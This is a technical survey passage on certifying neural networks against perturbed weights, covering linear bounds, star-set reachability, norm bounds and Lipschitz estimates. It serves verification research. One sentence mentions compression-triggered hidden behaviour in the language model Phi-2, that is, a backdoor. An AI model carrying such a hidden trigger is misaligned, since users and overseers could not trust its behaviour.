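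### Automatic bounds for any network

Early linear bounds required a new derivation for each type of network. Xu and colleagues replaced these derivations with a general procedure, which they compare to automatic differentiation, the technique software uses to compute gradients without a hand-written formula. The procedure treats a network as a graph of operations. Some nodes hold values that don't depend on other nodes, such as the input and the weights, and the rest hold the results of operations such as additions, products and ReLUs. Each type of operation needs one rule for bounding its result, and the procedure combines these rules for whatever graph it is given.

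This graph represents weights and inputs in the same way, so either can be uncertain. Perturbing the weights requires a rule for bounding the product of two unknowns, which earlier work on verifying transformers had already derived. With this rule, the same procedure covers several perturbed layers without switching to plain intervals for the final bound.

The procedure can run forward or backward. Forward mode expresses every unit as a linear function of all the uncertain weights, which takes a lot of memory. The watermark network from the previous section has 119,100 weights, so the functions for its 150 hidden units would need nearly 18 million coefficients per bound. Backward mode starts at the output and needs about 1.1 million coefficients for the nine class comparisons.

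Backward mode needs ranges for all the intermediate values to construct the ReLU lines and the McCormick inequalities, and running a separate backward pass for each value takes a lot of computation. A common compromise is to compute these ranges with plain intervals and use backward substitution only for the output. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with uncertain inputs, training with interval bounds took about two to three times as long as ordinary training, and training with linear bounds applied directly to the loss took about three to five times as long.

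In their experiment on weights, Xu and colleagues looked for solutions where the loss stays low in a whole region of weight space. They trained small networks with layers of 64, 64 and 10 units on two image sets, using 1% or 10% of the training data. They minimized the certified upper bound on the loss over a Euclidean ball around the current weights. Test accuracy tended to be better than with ordinary training, especially with very large batches. They say that side effects of this objective could explain the improvement.

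A certified bound on the average loss also limits worst-case accuracy. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. A misclassified example gives that class a probability of at most ½, so its loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69. If the average loss over a test set stays below L for every weight vector in the ball, then

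WA(e) ≥ 1 − L/ln 2

An upper bound L of 0.07 on the average loss guarantees about 90% accuracy. Because the procedure treats the average as one output of the graph, it can add the examples' linear bounds before maximising over the ball of weight perturbations. The same perturbation then applies to every example, whereas counting per-example certificates allows a different one for each. However, correctly classified examples with a moderate loss also raise the average, which weakens the accuracy guarantee.

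### Why the bounds loosen

Weng and colleagues computed certified radii for the last four layers of ten-layer networks, perturbing one layer at a time. They compared these radii with an attack that changes weights so that the network mislabels chosen images, measuring both in the largest-entry norm.

| Layer perturbed | Certified radius, MNIST | Attack size, MNIST | Certified radius, CIFAR-10 | Attack size, CIFAR-10 |
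|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.040 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |

On MNIST, the certified radius shrinks about 4,000-fold between layers 10 and 7, while the attack size falls by less than half. Weng and colleagues attribute the shrinking radii to bounds that loosen as they pass through more layers, and conclude from the attack sizes that earlier layers are more vulnerable. The difference in vulnerability seems much smaller than the loosening. The certificate is exact for the last layer, so the ninefold gap between the certified radius and the attack size there comes from the attack and its choice of images. At layer 7 the gap is roughly 21,000-fold, and most of the increase probably comes from the looser bound.

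Each undecided ReLU adds some error because its upper and lower lines differ, and later layers multiply that error. With plain intervals, the width of a unit's range in the next layer is the sum of the incoming widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. For example, in layers of 100 units with random weights of standard deviation √(2/100), a common initialization for ReLU networks, the absolute weights into a unit add up to about 11. ReLUs remove about half of the width on average, so the ranges widen by a factor of about 5.6 per layer and by more than 5,000 over five layers. A typical change to the activations stays roughly the same size because contributions from positive and negative weights largely cancel, but intervals ignore this cancellation.

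A wider range of possible outputs from one layer leaves more ReLUs undecided in the next, meaning their inputs could be positive or negative. This is why certified accuracy can fall quickly once the perturbation radius passes a certain size.

Perturbing more layers adds error even without any undecided ReLUs. *Closing the Loop* describes linear relaxation as exact at layers that only multiply by known weights and add constants. If the weights are uncertain, these layers multiply unknown weights by unknown activations. The larger of the two McCormick lower bounds can be up to er below the true product, where e is the radius of the weight and r is half the width of the activation's range. A layer with 100 inputs adds 100 such errors to each weighted sum, and each earlier perturbed layer has already increased r.

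Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive an exact formula for the smallest change to one layer that produces a chosen output, under an invertibility condition, but find no closed formula for several layers. Zubair and colleagues call Weng and colleagues' guarantees conservative and report that carrying richer sets through the network verifies up to 60% more images than earlier methods.

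### Splitting the weight box

A verifier can tighten any of these bounds by dividing the weight box into smaller boxes and bounding the margin in each. If all the pieces pass, the whole box is safe. In the three-weight network, dividing the range of w into n equal parts and using plain intervals on each gives

margin ≥ (1 − e)(1 − 2e) − 2e(1 + e)/n

The first term is the exact answer, so the error falls in proportion to 1/n. Two parts raise the certified radius from 0.20 to 0.27, ten parts to 0.40 and a hundred parts to 0.49. Dividing p or q, however finely, does not help, because one piece always contains the worst value of that weight together with the full range of h. Splitting is useful for weights whose effects reach the margin along several paths.

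Splitting the range of every weight creates too many boxes when a network has many weights. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), which splits boxes of inputs, multiplies the number of parts in each dimension to get the size of its initial grid. Halving the range of each of the 119,100 weights in the watermark network would create about 10^35,853 boxes. For a single test example, one can split the ranges of the 150 hidden values instead of the weights that determine them, but halving each range still creates about 10^45 boxes.

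Most verifiers, including Marabou, split on ReLUs, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how the resulting search tree can grow exponentially. Splitting on ReLUs removes the error from their linear bounds but not the error from multiplying weights by activations. In the three-weight network, every ReLU is decided at any radius below 1, so splitting on the ReLU cannot improve the interval bound of 1 − 5e. A verifier for several perturbed layers would also need to split weights or activation ranges.

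Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, extend backward linear bounds to uncertain weights, usually letting one parameter vary at a time. They split the parameter's interval into smaller ones when a single interval is too coarse, and pass undecided cases to an exact solver. In one of their examples, flipping a single bit changes a stored weight of −1 to −5, −3, −2 or 7. An interval from −5 to 7 would include many values that no flip can produce. Treating 7 separately leaves a much shorter interval, from −5 to −2.

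*IMC-CLINIC* (2026) branches over three settings that control how an analog accelerator clips its values. It computes a linear lower bound on the loss in each box of settings, discards every box that could not improve on the best known settings by more than 1%, and splits the rest. When no boxes remain, the best known settings are provably within 1% of the best possible. This search is manageable because it covers only three parameters. No published verifier appears to branch over a box in which thousands of weights vary. A practical version would need a way to find the few weights or hidden values whose ranges account for most of the error.

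## Reachable sets for perturbed layers

Interval and linear bounds describe each unit separately, with a range or a pair of lines. A reachable-set method instead carries forward one set that contains every activation vector a layer can produce, so it can record how the units vary together. *ModelStar* (Zubair and colleagues, April 2026) does this for uncertain weights. It builds on *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), which presents a method for uncertain images and fixed weights.

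### Star sets

A star set has a centre c, a list of directions v₁, …, vₘ and some linear constraints on the coefficients α₁, …, αₘ. It contains every point

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Cα ≤ d

The matrix C and the vector d define the constraints on the coefficients. For example, if the centre is (0, 0), the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coefficients are non-negative and add up to at most 1, the star set is a triangle.

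*Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) uses this form because two common operations on it are exact and need little computation. A layer with known weights W and biases b moves the centre c to Wc + b and each direction v to Wv, and leaves the constraints unchanged. Restricting the set to one side of a flat boundary, such as the points whose third entry is at least zero, only adds a constraint.

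### One direction for each uncertain weight

Suppose that one layer is uncertain and the input is fixed. The activations a that enter this layer are then known. Let Mⱼ be a matrix that is non-zero wherever the coefficient αⱼ changes a weight. The layer's weighted sums are

(W + α₁M₁ + … + αₘMₘ)a + b = (Wa + b) + α₁(M₁a) + … + αₘ(Mₘa)

The right side is a star set. Its centre is the nominal output, its directions are the vectors Mⱼa, and its constraints are the limits on each coefficient. The set is exact at this point, meaning that it contains every output the layer can produce within those limits and no others.

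If each weight has its own coefficient, Mⱼ contains a single 1, and the direction changes one unit by the activation that the weight multiplies. A matrix with several non-zero entries describes errors that vary together, such as drift shared by a group of devices. Each coefficient can have its own limits.

If only w varies in the three-weight network, the hidden value has centre 1 and direction 1, with a coefficient α between −e and e. Both scores use this hidden value, so the output layer gives them centre (2, 1) and direction (2, 1) with the same α. The margin is therefore 1 + α, which gives the exact radius of 1. Weng and colleagues bound the two scores separately, which certifies a radius of only 1/3.

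### ReLUs and the final test

A ReLU is easy to apply when its weighted sum z has the same sign throughout the star. If the sign can change, Tran and colleagues' exact method cuts the star in two at z = 0, leaves the positive part unchanged and sets z to zero in the other. Each ReLU can therefore double the number of stars, so a network with N ReLUs can produce up to 2^N stars.

The approximate method keeps a single star and represents the output of each such ReLU by a new coefficient, constrained by the three inequalities of Marabou's relaxation. Backward substitution has to choose one lower line for each ReLU, whereas the star keeps both as constraints in the final optimisation.

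The two-ReLU example from the section on Marabou also applies here if one coefficient, between −1 and 1, shifts the biases of a and b together. Exact splitting gives three stars rather than four, because b is never on while a is off. The single relaxed star still contains the false fault with margin −0.15.

At the output, a linear program checks for each wrong class whether the star contains a point where that class scores at least as high as the correct one. If no class has such a point, the example is certified. If one does, the conclusion depends on how the method handled the ReLUs. VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, part of the NNV toolbox documentation, explains that such a point is a real fault if the stars are exact, but that the answer is "unknown" if they are relaxed. Zubair and colleagues use relaxed stars in their experiments because exact propagation takes too much computation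 when many weights vary.

The relaxation needs a lower and an upper bound on each ReLU's weighted sum. Finding these bounds takes up most of the running time when an early layer varies, since each bound can require its own linear program. The number of programs grows with the number of units in later layers, and the size of each program grows with the number of coefficients.

### Merging directions

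A first layer with 784 inputs and 1,024 units has 802,816 weights. With one direction per weight and 1,024 entries per direction, the star would hold about 822 million numbers, most of them zero. ModelStar can replace these directions with a box that has one direction for each unit. The lower limit of each new coefficient is the sum of the lowest contributions to that unit, and the upper limit is the sum of the highest.

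In a fully connected layer whose weights vary independently, merging loses no precision. Each weight affects only one unit, so the units also vary independently and the exact reachable set is a box. The encoding for Marabou used the same fact to replace the weights with the weighted sums.

Merging loses information when one coefficient affects several units. This happens in convolutional layers, which apply the same weight at many positions in an image. Suppose a weight multiplies an activation of 1 at two positions, and the next layer subtracts one result from the other. Any change to the weight shifts both results equally, so their difference stays the same. After merging, the box also contains the case where one result rises by e and the other falls by e, so the difference appears to change by 2e.

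### A second perturbed layer

When a second layer varies, its input is already a star set, so the layer's new coefficients β multiply the earlier coefficients α. These products are nonlinear, so a star set cannot represent them.

ModelStar treats each product αⱼβₖ as a new coefficient that varies independently of its factors, between the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints. It then merges all the products into one direction per unit. If the incoming star has m directions and the layer has k uncertain weights and n units, the new star has at most m + n + k directions. Without merging, each of the mk products would have its own direction, which adds nearly 17 million directions for m = 256 and k = 65,536.

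The three-weight network shows what this costs. Write w = 1 + α, p = 2 + β₁ and q = 1 + β₂, with each change between −e and e. The margin is

1 + α + β₁ − β₂ + αβ₁ − αβ₂

The method lets each product vary freely between −e² and e², so its lower bound on the margin is 1 − 3e − 2e². In the true worst case, α and β₁ are −e and β₂ is e, and the two products raise the margin by 2e² instead of lowering it. The bound certifies radii up to about 0.28, compared with 0.20 for plain intervals and 0.5 for the exact worst case.

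The McCormick inequalities from the previous section give 0.5 on this network. They are linear, so a star could include them as constraints, but each product would then need its own coefficient, which merging avoids.

### Counts on fully connected networks

Zubair and colleagues tested ModelStar on an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 256, 256 and 256 units and a nominal accuracy of 99.72%. They used 200 images, 20 for each digit, and counted only images that the nominal network classifies correctly. Each weight in the chosen layer could change by up to a fixed percentage of the layer's weight range (its largest weight minus its smallest). If the weights range from −0.5 to 0.5, a 0.03% perturbation lets each weight change by up to 0.0003 in either direction.

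With the whole first layer uncertain by 0.03%, ModelStar verified 189 of the 200 images and Weng and colleagues' method verified 52. Zubair and colleagues could not find the code for that method, so they reimplemented it from the published algorithm.

*Weight Perturbation (ModelStar)*, VeriVITAL's tutorial for the toolbox, gives separate counts for 100 MNIST images. The last column refers to a bound that Tsai and colleagues compute from the norms of the weight matrices.

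| Layer | Size of change | ModelStar | Weng and colleagues | Tsai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 69 | 13 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 89 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 92 | 41 | 12 |
| 6 (last) | 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 (last) | 1.0% | 83 | 83 | 83 |

The methods agree on the last layer because no ReLU follows it and the test is exact. For each of the other 17 images at 1%, some weight change within the limit therefore causes an error or a tie.

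Layers 4 and 5 have the same number of weights, but ModelStar verifies fewer images when layer 4 varies. Zubair and colleagues attribute this to the extra ReLU layer that the reachable set must pass through. The network may also be more sensitive to changes in layer 4. An attack on the weights could help separate the two explanations by giving an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, but the experiments did not include an attack.

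The comparison shows a clear improvement over these two methods but omits others, such as Xu and colleagues' general procedure. For one layer, Goldberger and colleagues' encoding would allow a test against α,β-CROWN or any other strong verifier for uncertain inputs.

The gap between ModelStar and Weng and colleagues' method was widest when two layers were perturbed. With layers 3 and 4 perturbed, ModelStar verified all 200 images at some perturbation sizes where the other method verified none. Weng and colleagues' method switches to plain intervals at the second perturbed layer. The sign error in its published formula cannot explain the gap, because copying the error would have increased the number of images that method verified.

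These two-layer tests used changes of 0.001% to 0.03% of layer 3's weight range, smaller than the 0.05% to 0.2% used in the tests of layer 3 alone. Zubair and colleagues report no experiment with more than two uncertain layers.

They also tested VGG19, a much larger classifier with 16 convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Its first fully connected layer has 102,760,448 weights but only 4,096 units, so merging makes the calculation feasible. At 0.01% of the weight range, ModelStar verified 15 of 20 images and the rival method verified 8. At 1%, ModelStar took an average of 120 minutes per image. Twenty images are too few to draw strong conclusions about accuracy on ImageNet as a whole.

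### Convolutional layers

Zubair and colleagues found no other certification method for convolutional weights to compare with ModelStar. They tested a second MNIST network, with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, on 20 images, two for each digit. They perturbed one whole layer at a time. The table gives the approximate size of the largest change for which ModelStar verified all 20 images. The times are rough upper limits on the average over all the sizes tested, including sizes larger than those in the table.

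| Convolutional layer | Weights | Units | Directions merged | All 20 verified at | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 6,272 | no | 0.5% | under 800 s |
| 2 | 1,152 | 3,136 | no | 0.2% | under 6,000 s |
| 3 | 4,608 | 1,568 | yes | 0.05% | under 250 s |
| 4 | 18,432 | 3,136 | yes | 0.04% | under 60 s |
| 5 | 73,728 | 6,272 | yes | 0.03% | under 20 s |

Zubair and colleagues attribute the drop after layer 2 mainly to merging, which here treats shared weights as if they could differ from position to position. Some of the drop is probably real, because the weight counts imply that a unit in layer 1 sums 9 products and a unit in layer 5 sums 576, so the same change to every weight can shift the later unit much further. Running layer 3 without merging would show how much of the drop comes from merging, and should be feasible because layer 3 has only four times as many weights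 as layer 2.

The reachable set takes longer to compute for the second layer than for the first because the second layer's star starts with 16 times as many directions, even though it passes through fewer ReLU layers. For the first three layers, the time also grows roughly exponentially with the size of the perturbation. Layers 4 and 5 are faster because fewer ReLU layers follow them.

Zubair and colleagues varied only the fully connected layers of VGG19, because its convolutional layers have so many units that this method would require too many linear programs and too much memory.

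### Tests on aircraft networks

Two further experiments use networks from aviation. The first tests one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 units and recommends a horizontal manoeuvre to avoid a collision. ModelStar generally certified larger weight changes than Weng and colleagues' method on six safety properties, but took longer.

The second network predicts the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from hourly data, including vibration measurements, flight conditions and the type of mission. It has five convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Three of its six properties require the prediction to move in the right direction when a condition indicator changes, and the other three require small input changes to have small effects.

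In both experiments, Zubair and colleagues replaced the range of inputs in each property with its midpoint. A certificate therefore covers many possible weights but only one input, so it does not establish the original property.

### One example at a time

The counts above come from per-example certificates, so they may understate worst-case accuracy. A star can represent several inputs at once, but the input coefficients then multiply the weight coefficients, and the method must also box these products. VeriVITAL's *Weight Perturbation Verification (ModelStar)* lists joint verification of several inputs as unsupported.

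Unlike some earlier methods, ModelStar also has no formula that relates the size of the change to the output, so finding the largest change it can certify takes a series of separate runs.

### Every weight and bias at once

Other reachable-set methods let all the parameters vary together. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (Meyer, 2023) uses derivatives to bound the output. An output that always rises with one weight and falls with another is smallest when the first weight is at its lower limit and the second is at its upper limit. The method therefore bounds each derivative with interval arithmetic and uses these bounds to choose the limit at which to set each weight when evaluating the network. If a derivative can take either sign, the method subtracts an error term that grows with the width of that weight's interval.

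This method gives the exact answer for the three-weight network when the margin is the output. For radii up to 0.5, the margin never falls as w or p rises and never rises as q rises, so the method evaluates it at w = 1 − e, p = 2 − e and q = 1 + e, which gives (1 − e)(1 − 2e). Larger networks rarely have such simple derivatives.

Meyer applied the method to random ReLU networks with 20 units per layer, where the inputs, weights and biases all had random intervals within −1 and 1. The size of the resulting box, measured as the Euclidean length of the vector of output widths, averaged 21 for one layer, 2,144 for three and about 44 billion for ten. Because the input, weight and bias intervals were very wide, these results show how errors can build up with depth but do not predict the box size for small weight errors.

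He also tried to keep the output as an explicit function of all the uncertain weights. This requires storing a number for each product of weights along a path through the network, which would take up to 215 gigabytes for three layers of 20 units. With two layers, this approach took 368 seconds and gave a box of size 263, while the derivative method took 0.25 seconds and gave one of size 201.

*Star based Reachability Analysis of Interval Neural Networks* (Bondalakunta and Prabhakar, 2023) keeps the star form but allows the centre and the directions to be intervals. Multiplying by an uncertain weight matrix then takes only interval arithmetic, and the number of coefficients does not grow. The method splits the set in two at each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative.

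They describe this split as exact, but it can leave extra points in both parts. For example, suppose a star has no directions and its centre can be anywhere between −1 and 1. Cutting it at zero should leave the interval from −1 to 0 on one side, but their rule only checks that some centre satisfies the condition, so it keeps the whole interval from −1 to 1. The method is still sound because the result contains every true output.

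In Bondalakunta and Prabhakar's experiments, all the weights and biases of three ACAS Xu networks could vary by 0.00001, and the inputs covered a small range. The method produced between 36 and 378 stars per network and took 36 to 114 seconds. An earlier method based on mixed-integer programming took 321 to 595 seconds. Bondalakunta and Prabhakar do not report how wide the output ranges were, so it is unclear whether the sets are tight enough to certify a prediction.

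## Closed-form bounds from norms and margins

Interval bounds, linear bounds and reachable sets follow each test example through the network, one layer at a time. A norm bound instead describes each layer by a single number, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and combines these numbers in one formula. The formula takes little computation even for large networks. The bound is often loose because it adds up the worst cases of all the layers, even when no single perturbation can cause them all.

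### Multiplying the norms

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can increase the Euclidean length of a vector. Take a ReLU network without biases whose L weight matrices have spectral norms s₁, …, s_L, and add to each matrix W a perturbation D with a spectral norm of at most e. Let a be the nominal activations that enter some layer, and suppose that perturbations in earlier layers have changed them to a + g. The layer's weighted sums then change by

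(W + D)(a + g) − Wa = (W + D)g + Da

The right side has length at most (s + e)‖g‖ + e‖a‖. ReLU cannot increase the distance between two vectors, so the same limit holds after it. The length of a is at most the length of the input times the norms of the earlier layers. Starting with g = 0 at the input and applying the limit to each layer in turn gives

output shift ≤ ‖x‖ × [(s₁ + e) × … × (s_L + e) − s₁ × … × s_L]

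For an input of length 1 and e = 0.01, the bound has these values:

| Layers | Every norm is 1 | Every norm is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.051 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.105 | 52 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 110,000 |

If the vector of scores moves by a distance B, the gap between two scores shrinks by at most √2·B. The gap shrinks the most when one score falls by B/√2 and the other rises by the same amount. An example therefore has a certificate whenever its margin exceeds √2·B. With five layers, the margin must exceed about 0.07 if the norms are 1 and about 1.14 if they are 2.

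Solving the formula for e gives the certified radius directly. If every layer has norm s and the margin is m, the radius is

(s^L + m/(√2‖x‖))^(1/L) − s

For five layers, a margin of 1 and an input of length 1, the certified radius is about 0.11 when s = 1 and 0.009 when s = 2. The radius depends on the test example only through the ratio m/‖x‖, so sorting the examples by this ratio gives the certified accuracy at every radius.

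The radius e limits the spectral norm of each layer's perturbation D rather than the change to each weight. If every weight in an n × n layer can change by up to ε, this norm can reach nε. For a 100 × 100 layer, e = 0.01 therefore covers changes of only up to 0.0001 per weight.

In the three-weight network, p − q can serve as a single output weight that varies by up to 2e. Both layers then have norm 1, and the margin falls by at most (1 + e)(1 + 2e) − 1 = 3e + 2e². This bound certifies radii up to about 0.28, the same limit as ModelStar, while the exact radius is 0.5.

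A program can tighten the bound by measuring the length of a at each layer instead of estimating it from the norms. This also allows fixed biases, because they cancel in the difference. To be sound, the program needs an upper bound on each spectral norm. Power iteration, the usual fast method, approaches the norm from below and can therefore underestimate it. The Euclidean norm of the matrix's entries is always an upper bound, apart from rounding error.

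### Bounds on the gap between two classes

Tsai and colleagues derive similar formulas for the box, using sums of absolute weights instead of spectral norms. Suppose that only one layer before the last varies, and let a be the activations that enter it. Each of its weighted sums moves by at most e‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute activations. Each later hidden layer multiplies the largest change by at most R, its largest row sum of absolute weights. The gap between classes i and j then changes by at most

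e × ‖a‖₁ × (product of the later R values) × ‖w_i − w_j‖₁

where w_i and w_j are the output weights of the two classes. If only w varies in the three-weight network, the bound is simply e, which gives the exact radius of 1. If only the last layer varies, the bound is 2e‖a‖₁, as in the exact test for linear classifiers.

Plain interval bounds are always at least as tight as the single-layer formula if the comparison of the two scores is part of the last layer, because they use each unit's own range, while the formula applies the largest row sum to every unit. In ModelStar's comparison, the formula certified none of 100 images at a layer-4 perturbation for which ModelStar certified all of them.

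When several layers vary, Tsai and colleagues add one such term for each layer. Calculating each term requires the largest activations that perturbations in earlier layers can produce. To find these, they raise every weight by e, except in the first layer, where they raise or lower each weight depending on the sign of its input. They assume in their proof that this maximises the later activations, but this is not guaranteed when some weights are negative.

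The mistake can produce a false certificate. Take an input of 1 and two first-layer units with weight 1. Let the second layer have one unit with weights (1, 1) and 19 units with weights (1, −1). The correct class has weight 1 on the first of these 20 units, and all other output weights are zero, so the nominal margin is 2. At radius 0.1, the formula, as its proof derives it, bounds the loss of margin at 1.74, so it certifies the example. But changing the first-layer weights to 1.1 and 0.9, and choosing the worst allowed weights in the later layers, gives a margin of −0.08. Using the upper ends of interval bounds for the activations corrects the formula. The bound is then about 2.42, too large to certify the example. The single-layer formulas avoid this problem.

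### Looseness and depth

The layers of 100 units with random weights from the section on interval bounds show how quickly these products grow. Their largest row sum is about 13 and their spectral norm about 2.8, while plain intervals widen by a factor of about 5.6 per layer. Over five layers, the bound grows by a factor of roughly 370,000 with row sums, 180 with spectral norms and 5,500 with intervals, but a typical change to the activations stays about the same size. The spectral norm accounts for cancellation between positive and negative weights within a layer, but multiplying the norms assumes that each layer's most amplified direction lines up with the next layer's.

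The product formula can certify only a limited range of weight changes, however the network is trained. A nominal margin cannot exceed √2‖x‖ times the product of the norms, so the margin can exceed the bound only if the product of the factors (1 + e/s) is less than 2. If every layer can change by the same fraction e/s of its norm, that fraction must be below 15% for five layers, 7% for ten and 1.4% for fifty. Real networks usually have margins much smaller than the maximum, so their certified fractions are smaller too.

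### Training for smaller norms

Some of the looseness depends on the weights, so training can reduce it. Tsai and colleagues add two terms to the classification loss. One is their bound on how much the perturbation can reduce the margin. The other adds up the largest row and column sums of absolute weights in every layer.

The second term comes from their generalisation bound. The bound counts the training examples whose margin is less than the worst-case loss plus a chosen amount γ, then adds a complexity penalty for unseen data. This penalty grows with products of the weight norms and is divided by γ. With 1,000 training examples and 99% confidence, a further statistical term adds about 15 percentage points, so the guarantee is weak even if the other terms are small.

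They call the bound "non-vacuous" because the norm products fall as the training set grows. The word usually means that a bound guarantees an error rate below 100%, and falling norm products do not establish this.

The main experiments used a four-layer MNIST classifier, trained for a radius of 0.01 in every layer. An attack then changed the weights within a box, using up to 200 gradient steps.

| Attack radius | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, new loss |
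|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.3% | 80.3% |
| 0.005 | 19.0% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 9.7% | 39.8% |
| 0.02 | 8.9% | 39.6% |

Training directly against the attack gave only 10% to 14% accuracy. This was lower than with the new loss at every radius, but lower than with ordinary training only at radii 0.001 and 0.005. The new loss increased the time per epoch from 5.1 to 6.7 seconds. On CIFAR-10, an attack of radius 0.001 cut an ordinarily trained convolutional network's accuracy from 58.7% to 13.1%. The same attack cut the accuracy of one network trained with the new loss only from 42.7% to 38.7%, but without the attack that network was 16 points less accurate than the ordinary one.

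None of these figures is a certified accuracy, and a stronger attack might lower them. The MNIST accuracy hardly changes between radii 0.01 and 0.02, so the attack may have stalled there.

Shrinking the weights does not by itself make a network more robust. Halving every weight in a bias-free ReLU network leaves its predictions unchanged but halves both the exact and the certified radius. Lower norms help only if the margin shrinks by less than the bound does. The combined loss encourages this because its classification term is lower when margins are large.

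### The smallest change to one layer

Evans and Tanner start from a different question: how small can a change to one layer be if it has to produce a particular set of scores? For a single input, let a be the activations entering the layer, z its nominal weighted sums, and z* the weighted sums that would produce the chosen scores. The smallest change is

D = (z* − z)aᵀ / ‖a‖², with Euclidean size ‖z* − z‖ / ‖a‖

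Any part of D that acts only on directions perpendicular to a makes D larger without affecting this input. For several inputs, a matrix of activations replaces a, and its pseudo-inverse replaces aᵀ/‖a‖². The required change can then be very large if the inputs produce nearly the same activations but need different corrections.

In the last layer, lowering the correct score and raising the runner-up score by half the margin m each takes a weight change of size m/(√2‖a‖). This is the exact radius in the Euclidean norm because it matches the dual-norm test for linear classifiers. In earlier layers, a smaller change might produce a different set of scores with the same wrong class, so the formula gives only an upper bound on the exact radius.

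Finding z* requires inverting the later layers, at least near the nominal values. In the three-weight network, inversion is impossible when only w varies, because one hidden value cannot produce every pair of scores. ReLUs also generally prevent inversion, although a ReLU acts as the identity if its input is positive both before and after the change. If a layer has more units than there are classes, many choices of z* can give the same scores, and the formula gives the minimum only for the nearest one.

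Evans and Tanner tested the formula on one input to a five-layer network with leaky ReLUs, which are invertible because they scale negative values down instead of setting them to zero. They compared the formula with a search that trained one layer at a time to change the prediction, using three penalties on the size of the weight change.

| Layer | Size from the formula | Smallest successful change found |
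|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.112 |

For layers 4 and 5, the search came within about 7% of the formula. The larger gaps in other layers probably come from trying only three penalties. In layer 2, for example, the successful change went far past the tie, to a margin of about −15.

### Lipschitz constants in weight space

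For several layers, Evans and Tanner use a Lipschitz constant K, a number such that changing the weights by a distance r moves the scores by at most K·r. In the Euclidean norm, a weight change smaller than m/(√2·K), where m is the margin, cannot alter the prediction. This holds for any architecture, as long as K is valid for every weight change in that range. When several layers vary, no single K covers all possible weights, because products of weights change faster as the weights grow.

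One test of the bound used a ten-layer linear network and changed one layer at a time. For this network, K was the length of the incoming activations times the spectral norm of the product of the later matrices. Multiplying the matrices before taking the norm accounts for cancellation between layers, which probably explains why the bound stayed much closer to the measured changes than one would expect from a product of separate norms. The searches found no successful change smaller than the bound.

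This formula for K can fail when ReLUs separate the matrices. For example, two ReLU units with input weights 1 and −1 and output weights 1 and 1 compute |z|. The product of the two weight matrices is zero, so the formula gives K = 0, but |z| changes as fast as z. Evans and Tanner assume only that the activation function never increases distances, which is not enough to justify the formula.

For larger networks, they estimate K from the gradients of the scores at the nominal weights. In a test on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, one image had a margin of 2.55 and an estimated K of 564. The resulting threshold is a Euclidean change of 0.0032 in the weights, and the largest box inside a ball of that radius lets each weight move by only about one millionth. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, did not flip the prediction until the change was between 0.073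 and 0.091, or 23 to 29 times the threshold. Pruning does not move the weights in the most harmful direction, so this ratio probably overstates how loose the threshold is.

The threshold is not a certificate, because gradients at the nominal weights need not bound the change elsewhere in the ball. Suppose a margin equals 1 − 10·ReLU(w) and the nominal w is −0.1. The slope there is zero, so the estimate allows a change in w of any size, but raising w by 0.2 produces a tie.

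Evans and Tanner also apply these estimates to models in which compressing the weights triggers hidden behaviour. Using a linear approximation to the inverse of the later layers, they estimate that the weight matrices of the language model Phi-2 can be compressed from rank 2,560 to about 1,900 without changing the outputs. The Lipschitz estimate is more conservative, allowing compression only to about rank 2,100. They describe the linear approximation as a sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate.

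### Rescaling neighbouring layers

Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive number c and dividing all the weights out of it by c does not change the network's function, but it can change the norm bound. Some of this change is genuine, because the same radius now allows different relative changes to the weights. In the three-weight network, for example, doubling w from 1 to 2 and halving p and q to 1 and 0.5 reduces the exact radius from 0.5 to 0.25.

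Rescaling can also make the bound looser without making an example less robust. Suppose two layers of two units each have the identity matrix as their weights. For an input of length 1, the bound on the output shift is 2e + e². Multiplying the weights into the first hidden unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 changes the layers' norms to 10 and 1, and the bound rises to 11e + e². For the input (0, 1), however, the output still moves by at most 2e + e², because the rescaled unit outputs 0 under the unperturbed weights.

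In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) avoid this dependence with a bound based on paths through the network. Rescaling a hidden unit does not change the product of the weights along a path, because c and 1/c cancel. In the three-weight network, the two products stay at wp = 2 and wq = 1. Gonon and colleagues report that their bound is sharper than earlier ones and also applies to networks with skip connections, such as ResNets and U-nets. Certifying a weight ball with it would still require bounding how much the path products can change within the ball.

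## Certificates from random noise on the weights

Norm bounds loosen with depth because they multiply one factor per layer. Randomized smoothing needs no information about the layers. It replaces the accuracy at one weight vector with the average accuracy of many copies of the network, each with random noise added to its weights. This average can change only slowly as the weights move, however sensitive the network is. Sampling can estimate the average despite Wurm's hardness results, which concern exact answers about every weight vector.

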